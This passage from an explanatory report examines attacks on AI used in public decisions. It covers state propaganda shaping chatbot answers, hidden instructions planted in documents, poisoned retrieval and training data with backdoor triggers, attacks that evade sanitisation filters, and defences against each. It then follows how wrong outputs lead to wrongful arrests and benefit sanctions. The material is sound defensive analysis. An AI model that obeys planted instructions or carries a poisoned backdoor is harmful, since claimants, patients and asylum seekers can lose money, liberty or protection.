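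*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study by NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, found a similar pattern in 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1 per cent of these citations.

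These results also limit how much data voids can explain. The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the assistants had alternatives, and their share did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources. But citing a hostile source does not make an answer false, and most of the answers were factually sound.

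Counting links can also underestimate the network's influence. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia and X, so a chatbot could pick up a claim there without citing Pravda. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing any sources. The American Sunlight Project estimated that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers a month in the EU. That figure is the product of several rough estimates, one of which treats the number of people who use chatbots for news as if it were the number of monthly visits.

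For most questions in English, the Pravda network therefore seems to have little direct effect. The risk is greater for people who ask about poorly covered events or in a language where state media dominate. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. An official deciding an asylum claim may ask about a raid on one village or threats against a small religious group, and a persecuting government could supply most of the available text on such narrow questions. This is an inference, since none of the audits tested asylum questions. People looking for independent news in a language dominated by state media have the same problem, which affects their freedom to seek information.

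### Defences against planted documents

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to keep a model from following planted instructions: cleaning the input, fine-tuning the model, and restricting what it can do. Cleaning works well against invisible text. The office could turn each document into an image and give the model only the visible words. Marta's caseworker and the model would then read the same letter, and nobody would have to decide whether an applicant had cheated. This method can't remove visible instructions or false statements.

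Detectors that look for suspicious wording do worse. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two caught only 7 and 5 of the 100. The third caught 87, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 8,700 résumés. Most of the hidden text looked like ordinary professional experience, which these detectors are not designed to catch.

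Fine-tuning a model to treat documents as data reduces the share of injection attempts that succeed, but a low success rate can be misleading. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. A published rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many attempts each attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt after a failure.

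Restricting the model's powers limits the damage when an injection succeeds. A model that summarises files doesn't need to send email, change records or stop payments, and the office can block those actions with ordinary software that instructions in a document can't override. This protects Marta's payment and data better than her reputation. Even if the model can only describe her to a caseworker, a false description harms her, and the remaining safeguard is a caseworker who reads the file itself.

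A system can check the documents its retriever fetches for false ones. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88 per cent of attacks when the model read five documents, with false alarms in 13 per cent of clean cases. With ten documents, it caught 99 per cent but raised false alarms in 58 per cent of clean cases. Suppose caseworkers ask 10,000 questions and an attacker has poisoned the results of ten. With five documents per question, the detector would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,300 others. Fetching more documents may still help, because genuine ones can then offset the influence of the planted ones.

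Another defense is to reword each document before the retriever compares it with the question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that this can break some kinds of planted text. It should help most against strings of words tuned to a particular retriever, and less against plain false statements, which mean the same after rewording. Zou and colleagues found paraphrasing insufficient against their attack.

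Chatbot companies can also rank sources by reliability or exclude some of them. GDI tested a list of 191 excluded sites on Claude. The list cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), perhaps because other sites carried the same story. In an example from Maristany de las Casas, ChatGPT cited an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Exclusion also gives whoever writes the list power over what people can find. Labelling a source as state-run restricts readers less, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants rarely did it.

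Publishing accurate information helps when little reliable information exists on a topic. NPR reports that researchers, including Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they are in the training data. Getting them into the training data can take months, which is too slow for the official who needs an answer for the asylum file today.

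A benefits office can defend against planted documents more easily than a chatbot company can, because it doesn't need the whole web to answer questions about its own rules. It can limit retrieval to official guidance, record where each document came from, and show the caseworker the passage behind every answer. If an answer relied on a document saying that travel refunds count as income, the caseworker could check that claim against the published rules before writing to Marta.

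## How a corrupted output becomes a violation of rights

A false score or summary does no harm until someone uses it. Marta loses her payment only if her score crosses the threshold, a reviewer upholds the flag and the office acts on it. Even then, she can get the decision reversed if she learns the reason for it and appeals.

### From a flag to a sanction

Suppose 98,000 honest people claim from the benefits office in a year. The clean model wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. An insider then poisons the training data, and the retrained model flags 3 per cent. Reviewers clear 60 per cent of those wrongly flagged, and the office stops paying the rest. A quarter of those who lose their payments appeal, and every appeal succeeds.

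| Honest claimants | Clean model | Poisoned model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 2,940 | 1,960 |
| Cleared by a reviewer | 588 | 1,764 | 1,176 |
| Wrongly sanctioned | 392 | 1,176 | 784 |
| Still sanctioned after appeals | 294 | 882 | 588 |

These figures probably understate the number of wrong sanctions, because the office's reviewers now have three times as many honest people to clear. If they rushed and cleared only 50 per cent of them, the poisoned model would lead to 1,470 wrong sanctions instead of 1,176.

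The threshold can limit the damage. If the office investigates the 2,000 people with the highest scores each year, poisoning can't push the total above 2,000. But honest people will take the places of real fraudsters, and the number of flags will look normal. With a fixed threshold of 0.6, more people suffer, but the growing queue gives managers a reason to ask what has changed.

A reviewer can catch a wrong flag if she has evidence the attacker hasn't altered. For example, Marta's employer can confirm that the extra money was travel refunds. But a reviewer who checks only the payroll record will find the false €100 there and conclude that the model was right.

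If the office suspends payments while it checks, as HMRC did with Child Benefit, Marta can miss her rent even if the reviewer later clears her. A wrong flag may mean no more than a phone call for her if the office keeps paying during the check.

Marta's chance of correcting the decision depends on what the office tells her. If it writes that her payroll record shows €300 a month more than she declared, she can send her travel receipts, but if it writes only that she failed a risk assessment, she has nothing to disprove. An appeal body faces a similar difficulty if the office supplies the altered record as its evidence. A successful appeal corrects only one case, and the model will go on flagging people like her unless someone compares the appeals and looks for a common cause.

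### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets, though the cadets' figure rests on only 20 instances. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct recommendations.

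In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assessments with advice, the expert moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. The move corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced a new one in the other 38. Time pressure made these new mistakes larger but not more frequent.

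The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 of 560 assessments). This understates how often wrong advice persuaded the experts, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 140 of them (a hypothetical number), the experts would have given up a correct answer in 27 per cent of those 140.

If caseworkers upheld only 9 per cent of wrong flags, the poisoned model would cause about 265 wrong sanctions, compared with 1,176 in the table. But participants in both experiments formed their own view before they saw the advice. A caseworker usually sees the flag first and may never form an independent view, so she may defer more often. She may also uphold a wrong flag without any automation bias, because the records in front of her are false.

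People are also more likely to defer to an AI when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. An office that requires a written reason for clearing a flagged claimant, but not for upholding the flag, would probably sanction more people wrongly.

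Professionals may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker effects than the other six. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the answer and so had little reason to think hard about it.

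A caseworker's own stake in the decision may push her to accept a fraud flag, because her manager may blame her for clearing a fraudster and never hear about the honest claimant who gave up. *Right to Life, Liberty and Security of Persons* (Stahl, 2023) discusses a related problem, in which organisations hold the person in the loop responsible for harm although she controls only part of the system.

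### Wrongful arrests after false face matches

The best-documented harm from wrong outputs comes from American police using face recognition. These cases are evidence of what a wrong output does to a person, but not of tampering, because nobody has shown that an attacker interfered with the software. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists 14 people whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match. By September 2026 the known total was at least 16, according to a specialist quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The cases don't provide an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches the police ran, and the number of undiscovered wrongful arrests is unknown.

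Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler describe how a tentative match came to look like a fact. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, without explaining who had run the search or how. The bank investigator then told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county. None of the detectives checked whether she could have been in Maryland.

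The detectives did compare the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. But a face search is designed to return people who look like the suspect, so the resemblance adds little evidence beyond the match itself. For the same reason, if police put the matched person in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect, a witness will tend to choose that person. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such line-ups.

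Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis spent 17 months in jail because of a facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes how police ran the search with a blurred picture of a man in a hood and a medical mask. They then showed Gatlin's photograph to the victim, who had a brain injury and had repeatedly told them he could not remember his attackers. The victim first leaned towards another man, and chose Gatlin only after an officer encouraged him to think about features such as complexion and clothing. Gatlin's lawyer later obtained the body camera recording, and a judge threw out the identification.

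A judge who has to approve an arrest warrant could also review the identification, but only if police tell her where the name came from. Police in Louisiana cited "a credible source" and did not mention face recognition when they sought warrants against Randal Quran Reid and two other men for the same theft, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The same judge signed all the warrants.

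Human review sometimes works. When facial recognition matched Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, to a bank fraud suspect in North Dakota, the West Fargo police reportedly found nothing to corroborate the match and declined to seek charges. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo used the same match to get a warrant. Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, until her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. She says she lost her home and car in the meantime. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention concerned unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all of it.

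The harm can continue after prosecutors drop the charges. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman accused of trying to lure a child, had to borrow money and pledge his truck to get out of jail in Florida. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that his police photograph is still online and that people in his community still ask him about the case.

American courts have reached different conclusions about how much checking police must do. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, after a face search led to a line-up from which the victim picked her. White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, reports that a judge dismissed her claim in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the grounds for suspicion that US law requires for an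 arrest.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio to go ahead. He ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Osorio was working in Nebraska at the time of the crime. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective told the court he had found Osorio's photograph "using investigative tools".

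The two cases seem to differ in that only Woodruff had been picked out by a witness. If a line-up built around a face match counts as corroboration, police can meet the Kentucky judge's standard without collecting any independent evidence. Detroit has since stopped making arrests based on such line-ups.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Wrong flags did similar damage to families in the Netherlands. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. Many had made only a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to document part of their own contribution. The authority often demanded the whole benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Families went into debt, and some parents lost their jobs or homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

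From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. Without one, a reviewer can't tell which part of the application to check. The appeal step also failed, because until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. A parent could therefore lose even after proving that her mistake was trivial.

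The scandal shows that review and appeal can both fail for years, even when thousands of people complain. It doesn't show how much harm a corrupted model would do, because no attacker was involved and the model was only part of the cause. Officials also targeted many families through their own investigations of childcare agencies.

### Which rights an attack could affect

The main treaties are two United Nations covenants from 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) also binds European states. A wrong decision doesn't automatically violate any of these treaties, but it usually does if the authorities had no adequate grounds, used an unfair procedure or failed to take reasonable precautions.

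**Liberty and fair trial.** Article 9 of the ICCPR forbids arbitrary arrest, and Article 14 guarantees a fair trial. An attacker could send police a photograph of someone he wants arrested, expecting them to run a face search on it. Officers would come to the victim's workplace, and she might spend the night in a cell without knowing why they suspect her. Police may lawfully arrest an innocent person on reasonable suspicion, so whether they violated her rights depends on what they checked first. At trial, she needs to know that a computer identified her so that she can challenge that evidence. The British Post Office scandal shows how much can depend on such a challenge. Shadska, Nikolaev and colleagues (2024) report in *Human Rights in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that over 700 postal workers received penalties, including prison sentences, because faulty software had shown money missing.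 Their lawyers took years to prove the error.

Article 26 of the ICCPR prohibits discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate. Article 14 of the ECHR is narrower, because it applies only in connection with another Convention right. A fairness attack could make the office investigate more foreign nationals. Each would receive an ordinary letter asking for bank statements. Nobody could recognise the discrimination from a single letter, so exposing it would take someone who can compare the decisions on many people.

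**Privacy.** Article 17 of the ICCPR and Article 8 of the ECHR protect private life, family and home. If someone adds €100 to Marta's payroll record, an investigator may read her bank statements and visit her flat. That is an intrusion even if he clears her, so in the invented case it affects all 1,960 of the additional people flagged and not only the 784 whom the office sanctions. A system can also breach this right without making a mistake about anyone in particular. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated Article 8. Shadska and colleagues report that the court objected to the system's opacity and to the amount of personal data it collected. (SyRI was separate from the childcare benefits model.)

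Article 9 of the ICESCR recognises the right to **social security**. An attacker could poison the old cases so that the model flags people with Marta's figures, and she would notice only that her money had stopped. The UN committee that monitors the covenant expects authorities to have reasonable grounds for withdrawing a benefit, give notice and offer a way to challenge the decision. The United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so an American claimant must rely mainly on national law.

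**Health.** Article 12 of the ICESCR covers the right to health, and Article 6 of the ICCPR covers the right to life. An intruder in a hospital's image archive could alter a scan to hide a tumour, and the patient might learn of the cancer only after it had spread. Stahl describes a 2021 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues altered mammograms and caused a diagnostic program to misclassify 69.1 per cent of the cases it had previously classified correctly. Five radiologists each recognised between 29 and 71 per cent of the altered images as fakes, so a hospital can't assume that a doctor will notice what the program missed.

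**Asylum.** Article 14 of the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to seek asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention doesn't oblige a state to grant asylum, but Article 33 forbids it to return refugees to a place where they face persecution. A persecuting government could fill the web with pages describing a village as peaceful, and an official's language model could repeat this in a briefing. The official could then refuse an applicant from the village because her account conflicts with "available country information". This failure is among the most dangerous on the list because the state may deport her before her appeal succeeds.

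**Freedom to seek information.** Article 19 of the ICCPR protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Someone could poison a filter so that it blocks lawful pictures of a protest, much as Carlini and colleagues made a filter classify a harmless picture as indecent. A person who searches for the pictures would find nothing and might assume that none exist. A private company's filter does not by itself put a state in breach, but a government that blocks websites in response to propaganda may interfere with this freedom.

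### Confirmed attacks on public decisions

Attackers have changed decisions by public bodies, but mostly for their own gain. MITRE (2023), an American research organisation, describes an attack on a tax authority's face recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. The attack took place in Shanghai, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. Two people hijacked the camera input that the system used to check that a face was live. They gained access to the local government's tax system, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients from 2018 onwards.

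MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also includes the case of the New Jersey man who got forged licences past ID.me and into the process for paying unemployment benefits. Several other entries describe tests by researchers, including one in which a team used a printed pattern to fool a commercial face identification service.

The documented case that comes closest to an attack harming a particular person happened in Jacksonville, Florida. In May 2025 a man used a dating app to send sexual messages, along with two photographs of someone else, to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that a search on the pictures led police to a supermarket assistant manager called Nick, whom they arrested six days after the conversation ended. He spent a night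 in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, the youngest of whom was seven months old. The arrest cost the family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees.

Face recognition apparently worked correctly here, since the pictures did show Nick. The mistake was to assume that the man in the pictures had sent them, which a more accurate model would not have prevented. The Trib found no sign that police had sought account or phone data before the arrest. The man the Trib identifies as the real sender had a conviction for the same kind of offence. In 2018, investigators had identified him by checking his phone number as well as his pictures.

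This case shows that a false input can lead the police to arrest an innocent person. But the sender wanted to hide his identity from the supposed girl, and there is no evidence that he meant to deceive face recognition or to have Nick arrested.

The Lipps case raises a similar question about whether the software made an error. Police had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card, and Fargo detectives wrongly believed that the software had also examined pictures from the banks' cameras. Fargo's former police chief later pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card may not be the person who used it, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). The published accounts don't show whether the fraudster had copied Lipps's picture from social media, which would make the match correct, or the software confused two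 women.

None of these records describes someone poisoning training data or computing an adversarial example to make a public body punish a specific person. This finding is limited because catalogues like ATLAS depend partly on what organisations submit, and court files usually describe the police's conduct in more detail than the software. Apruzzese and colleagues also found no case caused by adversarial examples when they searched another incident database.

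### Why attacks might go unseen

Victims rarely see evidence of an attack. Marta has no access to the training data, so she would reasonably assume that a wrong decision was an ordinary mistake. In criminal cases, even the use of AI can stay hidden. According to Attack of the Fanboy, Nate Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, says that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about it. A defence lawyer who doesn't know that police ran a face search can't ask whether anyone tampered with it.

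An organisation that discovers an attack may also keep it from the public. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymised data about AI incidents. Confidentiality encourages organisations to report attacks they would otherwise keep secret, but the people affected by an attack may never learn of it.

All this explains how attacks could happen without leaving a public record, but it is not evidence that they do, because the record would look the same if nobody had tried. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against very frequent attacks, though its strength depends on how likely each attack is to be discovered. If each attack independently had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be 60 per cent after ten attacks (0.95¹⁰), but only 0.6 per cent after a hundred.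 The real chance of discovery is unknown and probably differs greatly between a forged photograph and a few relabelled cases in an archive.

### When the state is responsible

Human rights treaties bind states. A contractor who poisons the benefits office's archive for a gang commits a crime under national law, but neither the contractor nor the gang is a party to any human rights treaty. To complain of a human rights violation, Marta normally has to show that the state acted wrongly or failed to act when it should have.

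It is easier to show that the state is responsible if a public body made the decision. The benefits office is part of the state, so stopping Marta's payment is an act of the state even if an attacker deceived the office. The deception matters when judging whether the office acted reasonably, given what it knew and could have checked. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a state also answers for officials who abuse their powers or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity. This rule would probably cover a caseworker who uses her position to relabel cases. If she breaks into the system from home with a stolen password, she probably acts as a private person.

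If a private bank refuses Ruth a loan because someone altered her records, the refusal isn't an act of the state, but states must protect people from private wrongdoing as well as refrain from harming them. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for a private person's act if it fails to take due care to prevent the violation or respond to it. Stahl notes a similar duty under the treaties that protect the right to life.

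The European Court of Human Rights decided a case similar to Nick's in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). An unknown person had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Under Finnish law at the time, police could not make the internet provider identify that person. The court found that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life, although no official had written the advertisement.

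A state can meet its duty to protect even if an attack succeeds. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a threat to life, the same court asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identifiable person and failed to take reasonable measures. Few victims of data poisoning could meet that test, because the authorities seldom know who the target is. A claimant would do better to argue that the state lacked adequate rules or security in general. Published warnings such as the NSA's 2025 guidance make it harder for an office to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

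If the attacker is another state, that state may be responsible too. The victim would have to link the attack to the state's agents or to people acting on its instructions. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state has human rights obligations to people in other countries whom it harms only through a computer network.

Proof is difficult even against the victim's own state, but a court may consider who was supposed to keep the records. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the public hospital where she worked had read her patient file. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent consultations and recorded which department had viewed the file but not which person. The Finnish courts rejected her claim because she could not prove that anyone had looked. The European Court ruled in her favour because the hospital's poor record-keeping had left her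 unable to prove it. The case concerned people reading a file rather than altering it, but Marta could make the same argument against an office that kept no history of changes to its data.

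## Detecting tampering, limiting it and undoing the damage

If an office keeps a history of changes to its data, Marta can use it as evidence in a lawsuit. The history also gives the office its best chance of noticing an attack and later working out whose decisions the attack affected.

### Signed records and their limits

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, announced the data security guidance by the NSA and its partner agencies. Much of the guidance aims to make every change to the data visible. An office that follows it computes a hash of its archive, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one label. Anyone who approves a version of the archive or later revises it signs it digitally. The office stores each change as a new entry in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The NSA recommends verifying the database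 before each training run and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails.

Suppose the contractor alters 50 old cases to plant the fax backdoor. If he edits the file directly, its hash no longer matches and training stops. If he uses the proper channel, the ledger records 50 changes to "fax" under his signature. The ledger also records deletions, so it can expose the insider who drops 21 genuine records to make a model discriminate.

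But a hash can't show whether the data were true in the first place. If a caseworker records a false finding of fraud and signs it, the hash shows only that the label hasn't changed since. The odd but honest claims that the gang files by fax would also pass every check.

Text from the web is harder to protect because there is no approved original to compare it with. The NSA suggests that developers accept an item only if it appears on many websites. This rule would also discard true information that only one local newspaper reported, and a propagandist with 190 websites could satisfy it. The agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data on this scale.

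They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are only a few. This should help against relabelled cases like Marta's, because more genuine cases with the same figures would outweigh the false ones. Souly and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest that it would do little against a trigger that no genuine case contains.

### Checking labels and removing outliers

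The office can check the labels by having a second caseworker judge a random sample of old cases without seeing the first finding. If an insider has relabelled 70 of the 10,000 cases, a sample of 300 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The office may still attribute a single disagreement to differences in judgement. The same sample has only a 3 per cent chance of including one particular false record.

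A program can look for that record by listing cases with nearly identical figures and opposite labels. This works if the office records fifty details about each claimant, because two files will rarely match by accident. It is useless for the 400 cases that share Marta's three figures, because those already had conflicting labels before anyone tampered with them.

Other filters detect outliers, which are records unlike the rest. The reasoning, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that a poisoned record has to differ from genuine ones to have an effect. One common filter calculates the average record for each label and discards the records furthest from it, for example the furthest 5 per cent.

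Genuine records can be far from the average too. Suppose 6,000 of the old cases are honest. Of these, 300 concern seasonal workers who moved house five times. The other 5,700 claimants moved 0.5 times on average, and none moved more than twice. The average for all honest claimants is 0.725 moves. A filter that deletes the 5 per cent of honest cases furthest from this average will delete all 300 seasonal workers. If frequent movers are more common among the fraud cases, most of the frequent movers in that group will stay in the data. The model then learns that moving often is a sign of fraud, just as it did when an insider relabelled the honest movers.

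*FairOD* (2020) reports that outlier scores for a minority rise as the group gets smaller relative to the majority. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model they trained to recognise blond hair in about 16,000 photographs of celebrities, among which blond men were the smallest group. They added a backdoor by poisoning 1 per cent of the data, then applied a filter that repeatedly removes isolated records during training. They compared three versions of the filter to measure the harm done by removing genuine minority records.

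| Treatment of the smallest group's records | Accuracy on the worst-served group | Overall accuracy | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter never removes them | 54.8% | 93.9% | 0.3% |
| Filter works as designed | 40.5% | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| Filter removes them as early as possible | 34.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |

The filter stopped the attack in every version, so deleting the genuine records added almost no security, but it lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by 14 percentage points. An office that checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed this drop. On a second dataset, of birds, the drop was 3 to 7 points, some of which may be chance variation between training runs.

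Methods designed to help small groups give extra weight to records that are hard for a model to learn, and these often include poisoned records. On the full set of celebrity photographs, the backdoor succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time with one such method, compared with 0.3 per cent when the researchers stopped the method from giving poisoned records extra weight. Combining the method with the filter did not solve the problem, because a filter strict enough to stop the attack removed too many minority records for the method to help.

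A filter can do less harm than this. *Picket* (2020) tested one on census and marketing records. For most characteristics, the shares of genuine majority and minority records that the filter kept differed by less than 5 percentage points. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes removing suspicious records from one subgroup at a time, retraining the model and testing it on clean cases after each removal. The method needs clean cases from every group, which may be hard to collect. More simply, someone at the benefits office can read the 500 or so files that the filter picks out and delete only the false ones, though a developer with billions of web pages can't do that.

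Filters can also fail against an *adaptive attack*, one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) placed false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and would pass a filter that searches for isolated records. To get past filters based on averages, they searched for the most harmful records among those the filter would accept. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent despite these defences. Earlier attacks, designed without these defences in mind, had failed against them. The attacker in this study also knew the clean training data and the test cases, which few outsiders would know.

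### Limiting what a few false records can do

Some training methods are designed to give reasonable results even if some of the data are false. They often use robust statistics, which are measures that a few extreme values can't move far. In the earlier example of ten hospitals training a model together, an intruder at one hospital reported −50, which lowered the average by 5. If the server used the median instead, the result would be 0, because the other nine hospitals reported 0, and the weight would not change.

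The median would also ignore a hospital that truthfully reported −50 because it treats most of the patients with a rare disease. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested defences of this kind and found that they too made models worse for small groups.

A *certified defence* guarantees mathematically that no attack of a stated size can change a particular output. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a guarantee by splitting the training data into groups, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. The content of each record determines its group, so an attacker can't move genuine records between groups by adding false ones. Each added or deleted record affects only one group and can therefore change only one vote.

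Suppose the office splits its 10,000 cases among 51 models, about 196 cases each. On Marta's claim, 36 models vote to pay and 15 to investigate.

guarantee = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

That is 21 / 2, rounded down to 10. After ten records are added or deleted, the vote is at worst 26 to 25, and Marta still gets her money. An eleventh change could reverse the decision. A relabelled case counts as two changes, because the new label can move it to a different group, so the guarantee covers only five relabelled cases. If the office trusts the figures and worries only about labels, it can assign cases to groups by their figures alone. Each relabelled case then affects only one model, and the guarantee covers ten relabelled cases.

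This would stop an attacker with a single false record, but the guarantee does not cover the insider who relabelled 70 cases or the contractor with the fax backdoor. The contractor's 50 false cases would end up in about 32 of the 51 groups. If one such case were enough to change a model's vote, the office would pay the fraudster by 32 votes to 19.

Splitting the data also makes each model less accurate. The next table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 training images. Each guarantee in the table held for at least half of the test images.

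| Number of models | Accuracy, if any record may change | Added or deleted records tolerated | Accuracy, if only labels may change | Changed labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The versions that assume only labels may change are much more accurate, because every model can learn from all the images and only the labels have to be divided among the models. This is a good reason to protect the figures in old cases with hashes, since the office can then get a stronger guarantee about the labels. Results may again be worse for small groups of people. If only 150 of the office's old cases concern foreign nationals, each of the 51 models' shares contains about three of them.

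Later work has improved the bounds. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second vote between the two leading answers. In its main comparison, this raised the share of test images whose answers were both correct and guaranteed by up to 3 or 4 percentage points. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers guarantees for ordinary training, without splitting the data.

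The office would want to know how many records someone would have to change to reverse one claimant's result. For linear scores like the office's, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the exact number is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The paper also shows how to calculate a range that contains the number. The office could use this range to find the claims that depend on only a few old cases and have a person decide those.

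Guarantees are less developed for language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that existing guarantees only ensure that a classification will not change. A summary of Marta's file can change in many harmless ways, so a useful guarantee would have to rule out specific harmful changes, such as a false statement that she committed fraud.

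### Making a finished model harder to fool

*Adversarial training* prepares a model for altered inputs. At each training step, a program finds the change within the limit ε that most increases the model's error on each example, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered examples:

choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest J(x + η, y) with every element of η between −ε and +ε]

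The lender's two applicants show why this can reduce accuracy. Jonas would not repay a loan and Ruth would, but if ε is 0.1, someone could alter both files to show an income of €50,000, credit use of 50 per cent and five years at the address. No model can tell two identical files apart, so it must get one of them wrong. A model trained to resist changes this large has to accept errors on some people near the line between approval and refusal.

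In the experiment that made the method popular, Madry and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent, but accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent. A much more robust model, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), still classified only about 74 per cent of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks.

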